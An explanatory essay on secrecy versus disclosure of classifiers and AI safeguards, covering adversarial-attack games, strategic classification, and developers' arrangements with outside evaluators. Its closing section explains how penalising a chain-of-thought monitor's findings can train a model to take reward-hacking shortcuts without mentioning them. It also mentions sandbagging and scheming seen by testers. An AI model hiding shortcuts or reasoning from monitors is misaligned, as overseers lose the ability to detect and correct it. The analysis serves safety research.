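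| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 19.3 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 8.1 |
| ImageNet, undefended | 33.3 | 7.1 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.0 |

Attacks did the most damage when the surrogate matched the target. With one of the strongest attacks, switching to a defended surrogate raised the damage to defended CIFAR-10 models from 3.4 to 17.2 points. The attacker did not need to know which defense the target had. A surrogate that resisted attacks well was no more useful than one that resisted them poorly.

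Having a defense mattered more than hiding it. A defended CIFAR-10 model lost 8.1 points to an attacker who chose the right kind of surrogate, while an undefended one lost 19.3 points even to an attacker who chose the wrong kind.

### What an attacker gains from being told

The gap between 8.1 and 2.5 points overstates the value of knowing about the defense, because an attacker who isn't told can still guess. To account for this, the team compared two games. In one, the defender chooses a defended or undefended model and the attacker chooses a surrogate at the same time. In the other, the attacker chooses after seeing the defender's choice. The attacker's score in both games is the percentage of pictures that the target gets wrong.

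For one attack on ImageNet, the scores were:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to reveal their choice should pick the defended model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the target gets 36.41% of pictures wrong. A defender who can keep the choice secret does slightly better by sometimes picking the undefended model at random. If they do so with probability q, the attacker's two options give

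58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) and 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

The two are equal, at 36.07%, when q is about 0.215. An attacker who is told the defender's choice therefore gains 0.34 percentage points.

Leaving a model undefended can help in this example because undefended models make fewer mistakes on ordinary pictures, about 24% compared with 28% for defended ones. The attack with a defended surrogate did more damage to undefended models, but they still made fewer mistakes in total. If both kinds of model had been equally accurate on ordinary pictures, the defender would always have chosen the defended one, and the attacker would have gained nothing from being told which kind was in use.

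When the attack method was fixed, knowing whether the target was defended gained the attacker an average of 0.46 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 0.33 on ImageNet, or about 17 of the 5,000 ImageNet test pictures. These averages exclude attacks for which the knowledge made no difference. Across all nine attacks, the average gains were about 0.25 and 0.22 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, the gain was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet.

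Attackers could gain much more by choosing their surrogates more sensibly. Earlier tests of these attacks used only undefended surrogates. An attacker who also considered defended ones would gain 12.58 points on CIFAR-10 and 4.22 on ImageNet, without learning anything about the target.

Fenaux and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that "obscuring the defense status is a beneficial strategy for the defender". The largest gain for any attack was 1.04 points, and to deny the attacker that gain, the defender has to run an undefended model some of the time. The defender could publish the probability q, because an attacker who knew it still couldn't score above 36.07% in the example. Only the random choice has to stay secret, which makes it more like Kerckhoffs's key than a secret design. The games also allow only one attempt, and randomized defenses lose much of their value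 against attackers who can try again.

The team expects secrecy to help more when a defender can choose among several very different defenses, but did not test this. The experiment also can't show how much publishing a whole design would help attackers, because it assumes throughout that the target's weights are secret.

### When honest people need to know the rule

In these games, the only person trying to change the classifier's decision is an attacker. But a creditworthy borrower may also pay off a credit card before applying for a loan because they expect it to improve their score. Researchers call the study of such situations strategic classification. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, asked whether a firm that plans for this behavior should also hide its classifier. They defined the "price of opacity" as

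price of opacity = err(f, f̂) − err(f, f)

Here f is the classifier that the firm uses, and f̂ (read "f-hat") is the classifier that people think it uses, judging by other people's results. The term err(f, f̂) is the firm's error rate when people adapt to f̂ but the firm judges them by f. The term err(f, f) is its error rate when people know f and adapt to it. The general formula is

err(f, f̂) = P[ h(x) ≠ f(Δ(x)) ]

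where x is a person's original features, Δ(x) is what the person presents after adapting to f̂, h(x) is the correct decision and P is the share of people for whom the statement in brackets is true. If the price is positive, the firm makes more mistakes by hiding its classifier.

Suppose applicants with a score of 10 or more are qualified for a loan, and anyone can raise their score by up to 2 without becoming more creditworthy. The lender allows for this by setting the cutoff at 12. If applicants know the cutoff, every qualified applicant can reach it and nobody else can, so the lender makes no mistakes.

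Now suppose the lender hides the cutoff and applicants believe it is 11. Someone with 10.5 raises their score to 11 and stops. Someone with 11.5 does nothing, thinking they have already passed. Both fail, as does everyone else between 10 and 12. If applicants instead believe the cutoff is 13, those between 10 and 11 could reach 12 but don't try, because they can't reach 13.

| Original score | Cutoff known to be 12 | Believed to be 11 | Believed to be 13 |
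|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10 | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| 10 to 11 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 11 to 12 | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| 12 or more | Pass | Pass | Pass |

If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 20, the price of opacity is 10 percentage points when applicants believe the cutoff is 11 and 5 percentage points when they believe it is 13.

A nearly correct belief about the cutoff can do just as much harm. If applicants thought the cutoff was 11.9, everyone between 10 and 12 would still fail, because nobody would go beyond 11.9. Ghalme and colleagues saw a similar effect in a simulation where many people were close to the line between qualified and unqualified. The harm from hiding the classifier remained about 30 points even after people had learned the cutoff almost exactly. Real applicants would probably leave themselves a margin, which would reduce the harm.

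### A test on loan data

The team also tested the idea on 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a website where people lend money to one another. They used six features, including available credit and length of credit history, and counted a borrower as creditworthy if Prosper had graded the request B or better. The lender's classifier was designed to account for borrowers who adapt. When simulated borrowers knew the classifier, it was about as accurate as an ordinary classifier used on borrowers who did not adapt.

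The researchers then hid the classifier. Each simulated borrower saw a sample of other people's requests and the lender's decisions, inferred a likely rule and adapted to it. When borrowers saw only a few examples, the price of opacity was about 9 percentage points, and roughly half of the creditworthy borrowers were refused but would have passed if they had known the rule. Even when each borrower saw 4,096 examples, far more than most real borrowers could collect, it was still about 4 points.

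In another version, borrowers learned only from their friends on the site and those friends' friends. One borrower would have been approved without changing anything. But the lender had refused all but one of her contacts, so she wrongly concluded that she needed to change her features, and she was refused after changing them. Secrecy therefore did more harm to people with few useful contacts.

No real borrower changed anything in this experiment, and the "correct" answers were Prosper's own grades, not records of who repaid. The figures are better evidence that hiding a classifier can do a lot of harm than of how much it would harm a real lender.

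Part of the price of opacity arises because the lender designed its classifier for people who know the rule and then hid the rule from them. In the cutoff example, a lender that expected nobody to adapt would set the cutoff at 10 and make no mistakes if nobody did. Ghalme and colleagues show that a firm can learn a suitable classifier if it knows how people will respond. But a firm that hides its classifier usually doesn't know what people believe about the classifier, so it can't easily predict their response.

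Hiding a classifier can also reduce the firm's errors, as it did in one of their simulations. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which scores are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and only people with at least 1.9 are qualified. People would raise their score by up to 1 if they were sure of passing, and the cutoff can't be higher than 2. If the firm publishes a cutoff of 2, everyone with a score above 1 raises it to 2 and passes, so the firm wrongly accepts 45% of all applicants.

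If people instead think there is a 90% chance that the cutoff is 1.8 and a 10% chance that it is 2, the firm makes no mistakes. Unqualified people go no further than 1.8, or stay where they are if already above it. Qualified people are close enough to 2 that they find it worth going that far in case it is the cutoff. Publishing worked for the lender because the lender could raise its cutoff enough to offset people's efforts, which this firm can't do.

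### Classifiers that keep changing

A firm that hides its current classifier may still have revealed its old ones, as when universities publish past admission cutoffs. Shao, Xie and Yang (2025), in *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, modeled people who estimate the current classifier from a weighted average of earlier ones. The latest one they know has a weight of 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. The weights of a long history add up to

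1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ)

which is roughly how many past classifiers still influence people. The researchers proved that in some cases hiding the current classifier multiplies the number of mistakes by about this factor. It is 2 when γ is 0.5, 10 when γ is 0.9 and 100 when γ is 0.99.

The extra mistakes happen because people keep relying on old results after the rule changes. Suppose a college has long favored applicants who take one optional course, then finds that it should favor a different one and switches without announcing it. Qualified students keep taking the old course until enough years of results under the new rule outweigh the earlier ones. In the meantime, the college wrongly rejects them, although its new rule is correct. In the case Shao and colleagues used for their proof, a decision-maker who announces each rule makes only one mistake.

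Hiding the classifier also makes it harder for the decision-maker to learn from mistakes. People who know the rule and can't satisfy it have no reason to change their features, so a rejected application shows their real ones. If people have to guess the rule, they may change their features and still be rejected, and the decision-maker can't tell which of several original profiles they started with. In some cases, this multiplies the number of mistakes by the largest number of profiles that people can make look identical.

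These factors compare worst cases. The proofs assume that applicants arrive in the most damaging order, the decision-maker never acts at random and a perfect classifier exists, so a γ of 0.9 doesn't mean that a real college would make ten times as many mistakes. If there are only a few possible classifiers, a cautious decision-maker can keep the total number of mistakes low however long people's memories are.

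Against attackers, this slowness would be an advantage, which is one reason that frequent retraining worked against spam.

### Revealing only part of a classifier

A firm can also choose something between full disclosure and full secrecy. Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026), in *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, give the example of a company that announces its job interviews will test either problem-solving or knowledge of algorithms, without saying which. Applicants who are good at both are ready for either interview, but those who are good at only one have to improve at the other to be sure of passing, and some will find that too much work.

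In a test on artificial data, a fully disclosed classifier made the right decision 88.4% of the time. Announcing two possible classifiers and using one of them raised this to 94.5%, and announcing three raised it to 99.2%. Hikri and Rosenfeld proved that hiding only the cutoff can't improve on the best accuracy possible when nobody adapts, though it may discourage some people from adapting.

They also used census data to predict whether people in Alabama had jobs, again with simulated behavior. When they trained a classifier for full disclosure and added uncertainty afterward, accuracy quickly fell to 50%, no better than chance. When they designed the classifier and the uncertainty together, accuracy rose as they allowed more uncertainty, then leveled off. This supports the view that much of the harm comes from hiding a classifier that was built to be public.

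The people in this model change their features only if they are sure to pass every classifier on the list. That may be realistic for someone with one chance at a job, but a spammer loses almost nothing when a message fails and could try the easiest option first.

### When only attackers adapt

Honest people bear most of the costs of secrecy in these models. Ghalme and colleagues proved that hiding a given classifier can turn acceptances into refusals but never refusals into acceptances. People who know the rule will pass if they can, so not knowing it can't help them. The price of opacity is therefore

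(share of people who are qualified and refused because of secrecy) − (share who are unqualified and refused because of secrecy)

For the lender, secrecy affected only qualified applicants, so the price was positive. If only attackers change their behavior, the first term is zero and the price can't be positive, so hiding the classifier either reduces mistakes or makes no difference.

Cohen and colleagues proved a similar result for people judged by a single score. Revealing nothing about the cutoff never lets through more unqualified people than publishing it does, but publishing it minimizes the number of qualified people who are refused. A lender has to weigh these two effects. Publishing has no such benefit for a monitor whose honest users don't adapt.

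The cutoff example gives a different result for a malware filter. Suppose the filter scores files for harmlessness and accepts those with 10 or more. Harmless files score at least 10 without adjustment. Malicious files score below 10, but attackers can add up to 2 points. If attackers know the cutoff, every malicious file that starts at 8 or more gets through. If they believe the cutoff is 9, they raise scores only to 9, and the filter blocks every malicious file. If they believe it is 11, they adjust only the files that start at 9 or more, and only those get through.

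The lender could safely publish its cutoff because it had raised the cutoff to 12 and honest applicants had raised their scores to meet it. If the filter's owner raised the filter's cutoff to 12, it would block every harmless file scoring between 10 and 12, because the people who wrote those files don't know they need to adjust them.

Secrecy helps the filter only if the attacker stops too soon. An attacker who can keep testing files will soon find the cutoff, and one who always adds the full 2 points doesn't need to know it. Secrecy therefore helps more when each extra change makes the attack more expensive or less effective.

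Most real defenses face honest users who adapt, as well as attackers. A shop may reword a newsletter that a spam filter blocked, and a security researcher may rephrase a question that a chatbot refused. Much like the borrowers, they can fail when they should pass because the defense is secret. In *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022) criticize the usual assumption that everyone wants a positive decision, and they examine cases in which users' incentives align with the system's. A model of a monitor would need to include at least honest users who want it to judge them correctly and attackers who want it to be wrong.

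Honest users have less reason to adapt to a silent monitor, because they don't see its decisions. So the argument that people need to know the rule to pass is weaker for silent monitors than for blocking filters. But these models leave out the benefits of outside scrutiny.

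## What do AI developers disclose about their safeguards, and to whom?

A company can get outside scrutiny of a safeguard without publishing everything about it. The company can decide separately whether to reveal that the safeguard exists, what policy it enforces, how it works in general, how it performed in tests, and what its exact thresholds and weights are.

Some of these facts help an attacker much more than others. Users whose requests a chatbot has refused already know that some safeguard exists, so the company reveals little by confirming it. With the exact weights, those users could test new wordings in private, as Skylight tested disguised malware on its own copy of CylancePROTECT. Announcing a silent monitor reveals more than confirming a filter, because the people it watches might never have noticed it. The announcement may make attackers more careful, but it may also deter some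 of them.

### What the companies publish

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes five of its more than 90 pages to how the company protects one of its recent models. They cover the model's training, safeguards that act while people use it, monitoring and account enforcement after launch, and controls on the AI itself. Five pages is enough to name each layer and explain its purpose, but not to specify a classifier.

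A later eight-page chapter covers tests of the safeguards against misuse. It deals with their coverage and how well they withstand jailbreaks, for both cyberattacks and weapons such as chemical and biological ones. The chapters on what the model could help an attacker do have a separate heading for outside testing, but the safeguards chapter does not. This may only reflect how Google arranged the report.

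OpenAI groups its safeguards by stage in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026. During research, it keeps models in sandboxes (closed computer environments). When its own staff use a model, it tests the model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend) and monitors it closely. Once the public can use the model, OpenAI adds protections against large-scale misuse. An attacker who reads this learns that OpenAI uses both blocking filters and monitors, which most attackers would already have assumed.

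Companies also publish some information because of new regulation. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework explains how the company's practices fit California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The risks it covers include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI. A separate document, the Preparedness Framework, describes how OpenAI manages the most serious risks. OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond what the law currently requires.

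Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models, with some passages removed. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, has seen fuller versions. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had a copy of the February 2026 report that included five passages missing from the public version. It had also seen a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions.

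Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives two reasons for withholding information about the company's safety work. Some of it could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power or training. The risk of misuse is a strong reason to hide a filter's weights. But commercially sensitive information can include facts that wouldn't help anyone get past a filter, so omitting information from a safety report does not necessarily protect a safeguard.

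### What a good test result depends on

Test results are probably the most useful of these disclosures to the public, but only if the company also explains who attacked the safeguard and under what conditions. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) found in *The Attacker Moves Second* that most of the 12 published defenses they tested were far weaker against attackers who adapted to them than against fixed attacks. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario, including those where the fixed attacks had failed completely.

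The adaptive attackers had feedback and plenty of computing power as well as knowledge of the design, so this does not show how much that knowledge helped them. Nasr and colleagues tested each defense in isolation to see whether it could be beaten at all, not how much work that would take. The same attacks could take much more work against a company that combines several safeguards and bans accounts.

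OpenAI has some evidence that testers with deeper access find more. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company let several organizations read models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This let them spot deliberate underperformance or scheming that they might not have recognized from the answers alone. Some testers in cybersecurity and biology also used versions of a model without safeguards, so they could measure the model's abilities apart from those safeguards.

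The six testers who found weaknesses in Brown and colleagues' monitor also knew its design. Neither case included a comparison group with less knowledge, so it is hard to tell how much the extra knowledge helped. Outsiders who know more can at least look for more kinds of problems.

A company can also publish the changes it made in response to outside criticism. While preparing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its method for estimating the most harm someone could do by retraining the model. OpenAI changed the method in response, listed the recommendations it had adopted and explained why it rejected others. Readers learn more about the review from that record than from a statement that outsiders took part.

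### Publication by permission

Access usually comes with restrictions on what outsiders can publish. In November 2025, OpenAI said it reviewed and approved assessors' publications to protect confidential information and check facts. The contract excerpts it released show that this power could be broad.

One excerpt required assessors to get written approval for any research publication. It also made the outputs of unreleased models confidential, along with any work assessors produced using them. An assessor who found a weakness before a model's release would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to describe it. Another excerpt let researchers publish noncommercial work without approval if their results came from a version that was already public.

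A third provision made the terms of the agreement confidential too, so an assessor could not freely explain to readers how much control OpenAI had over the report. OpenAI improved matters by publishing the excerpts itself, and several assessors had by then published their findings, including METR on GPT-5. But readers had no good way to tell whether a report was short because the investigation was narrow or because many passages had been deleted.

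METR worked under similarly strict terms when it reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. As Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company but did not change its conclusions.

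A company's veto can affect a review even if the company never uses it, because reviewers may avoid writing something they expect the company to block. There is no sign that this happened here. Jurkovic and colleagues disclosed the veto, so readers can take it into account. They also called the review relatively lightweight, since it relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

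### What Anthropic removed

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It wanted to narrow the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. It said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially.

Anthropic gave up the power to veto reports by METR's six-member team, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes that the company can still require METR to redact certain sensitive findings.

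Three weeks later, METR published a study that shows how much this remaining power can matter. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the study. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

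Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR could tell readers that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Even making the table was difficult, because describing some of the redactions clearly would have revealed what Anthropic wanted to hide.

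Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are, but can't check whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Even the full evidence might not have settled this, since METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain about it.

Outsiders can still tell the public something useful under these terms. On the same day, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but METR thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR had seen the private version of the Risk Report and other internal data, so its disagreement is stronger evidence than a guess from someone without that access.

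Anthropic made these redactions for competitive reasons, not to prevent anyone from evading a safeguard. It might redact more or less from a report about a monitor, where it would have to consider attackers as well as competitors.

### Who learns about a monitor's weaknesses

METR has also tested Anthropic's monitoring of AI agents. METR (2026) sent its full 26-page report on the exercise to Anthropic and shared a redacted copy with only some of its own staff. In May 2026, about two months after announcing the exercise, it published more detailed findings as part of a wider study.

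That study, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), examined the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part and gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' chains of thought. METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions beyond what the report noted.

Sharing weaknesses in this order is a form of staged disclosure. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before outsiders publish them. If the repair takes longer than the agreed delay, the assessor has to choose between a vague report and one that helps attackers.

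### OpenAI's embedded assessors

In November 2026, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire for their staff to work with it as "embedded assessors" (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Goodfire studies what happens inside AI models. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but it will publish some of them.

The other three have more to do with checking the company's safeguards. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts). In particular, it will look for failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, according to the company's announcement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI and METR had recently tested one of the company's monitors and have provisionally agreed to assess monitoring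 again.

Apollo Research published its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and on Twitter, and Transluce published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | Transluce | Apollo Research |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Six weeks | Four months |
| Subject | How well OpenAI's tests capture behavior such as deception | Whether models try to undermine control over them, and whether anyone would notice |
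| What OpenAI can ask them to remove | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable |
| Other limits on publication | No results about models that only OpenAI's staff can use | Nothing from conversations with staff, unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What they can tell readers about the limits | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions | How redactions affected the conclusions, and whether OpenAI refused to confirm something |

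The last row shows the clearest improvement on the 2025 contract whose own terms were confidential. Apollo Research considers the right to explain its conditions and limitations essential to the deal. Transluce will also describe its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should make them easier to compare with other assessors'.

Transluce cannot publish results about OpenAI's internal models, which seriously limits its public report. Its staff will have access to at least one such model. If they find that it behaves deceptively in OpenAI's tests in a way that released models do not, they must leave that result out of the public report. They can include it in the unredacted version, which goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

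OpenAI also must approve the Transluce staff who take part, and it decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce receives no payment, though OpenAI covers its computing costs. These terms protect OpenAI from careless or conflicted assessors, but they also give it a say in who examines it and what they can see.

Some critics thought the program broke a promise. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in September that the company would match Anthropic by giving outsiders employee-level access. Transluce says its own access is not comparable to an employee's. *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that AI safety researchers told NPR the program fell far short.

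Mowshowitz agreed that OpenAI had not met Altman's commitment, but he welcomed the program because it had credible partners and valuable subjects to investigate, and because OpenAI started it voluntarily. The program gives access to monitoring records and unreleased models, which is much more than most outside researchers get, though six weeks on site will not reveal everything an employee would know. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027.

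### Trusting the assessors' judgment

Even if assessors had complete access, the public would still have to rely on their judgment. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that people can't develop safety standards by relying on assessors' judgment. She values independent assessors but thinks talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because AI companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute.

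Cotra points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Financial auditors, by contrast, have accepted rules for what counts as revenue. Without settled methods, two competent assessors could see the same secret evidence and disagree, as METR and Anthropic did about the early warning threshold. If the evidence is public, other researchers can at least work out why the assessors disagree and suggest better measurements.

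Her argument is strongest for test results and the methods behind them. It is weaker for a filter's exact threshold, which an attacker could use directly, while other researchers can usually learn more from the filter's error rates. For some results, the case is mixed. If an assessor reports that a monitor misses a particular kind of behavior, researchers can study the weakness, but attackers can also try to exploit it.

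Cotra also raises a problem with the alignment test scores that many companies already publish. It is hard to tell whether a model has become safer or has only learned during training how to do well on the tests. A model can also learn during training to satisfy a monitor without becoming safer, even if the monitor's design is secret.

### When training gives away what a monitor wants

Suppose a developer wants to discourage a model from taking shortcuts, which are ways of getting a good score without doing the task as intended. During training, the developer runs a monitor on the model's written reasoning and lowers the model's score whenever the monitor finds a shortcut there.

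The model may then take fewer shortcuts, or it may only stop mentioning them. Anyone who judged the model by what it wrote would see the same improvement either way.

A hypothetical scoring system shows how the second outcome can happen. Honest work earns the model 6 points on average and a shortcut earns 10. The developer subtracts 5 points whenever the model's reasoning mentions a shortcut.

| What the model does | Points for the task | Penalty | Total |
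|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Takes a shortcut and mentions it | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Takes a shortcut without mentioning it | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Training makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Penalizing shortcuts that the model mentions in its reasoning makes them score worse than honest work, as the developer wanted, but unmentioned shortcuts still score best. If the model sometimes happens to take a shortcut without mentioning it, training will make it do so more often.

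This can happen even if the model never studies the monitor or knows that it exists. Unlike a spammer who sends random variations of a message to get past a filter, the model does not have to be trying to evade anything, because training reinforces the attempts that score well. The model may also make a huge number of attempts and receive an immediate, consistent score for each, conditions close to the ideal ones for an attacker in the theorems about hidden classifiers.

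Keeping the monitor's design secret would not prevent this, because the model gets the information from the monitor's scores. A model's reasoning is more likely to reveal its shortcuts if nothing in training rewards hiding them. The size of the effect in practice would depend on the model and the penalty, and can't be estimated from the invented scores.

A developer can leak some of the same information without using a monitor in training. Suppose it trains eight versions of a model, runs a secret monitor on each and keeps the one with the fewest warnings. That version may be the best behaved, or it may be the one whose bad behavior the monitor is worst at detecting. Choosing one of eight versions leaks at most three bits, far less than a penalty applied throughout training, but the developer may make many such choices over the years.

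An outsider who tested only the finished model would struggle to discover that its developer had penalized the content of its reasoning. Apollo Research should be better placed to look for this at OpenAI, because one of its questions is whether the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine control would be detectable. According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI will give Apollo selected model versions from different points in training, along with relevant training data and records of how the company intervened.
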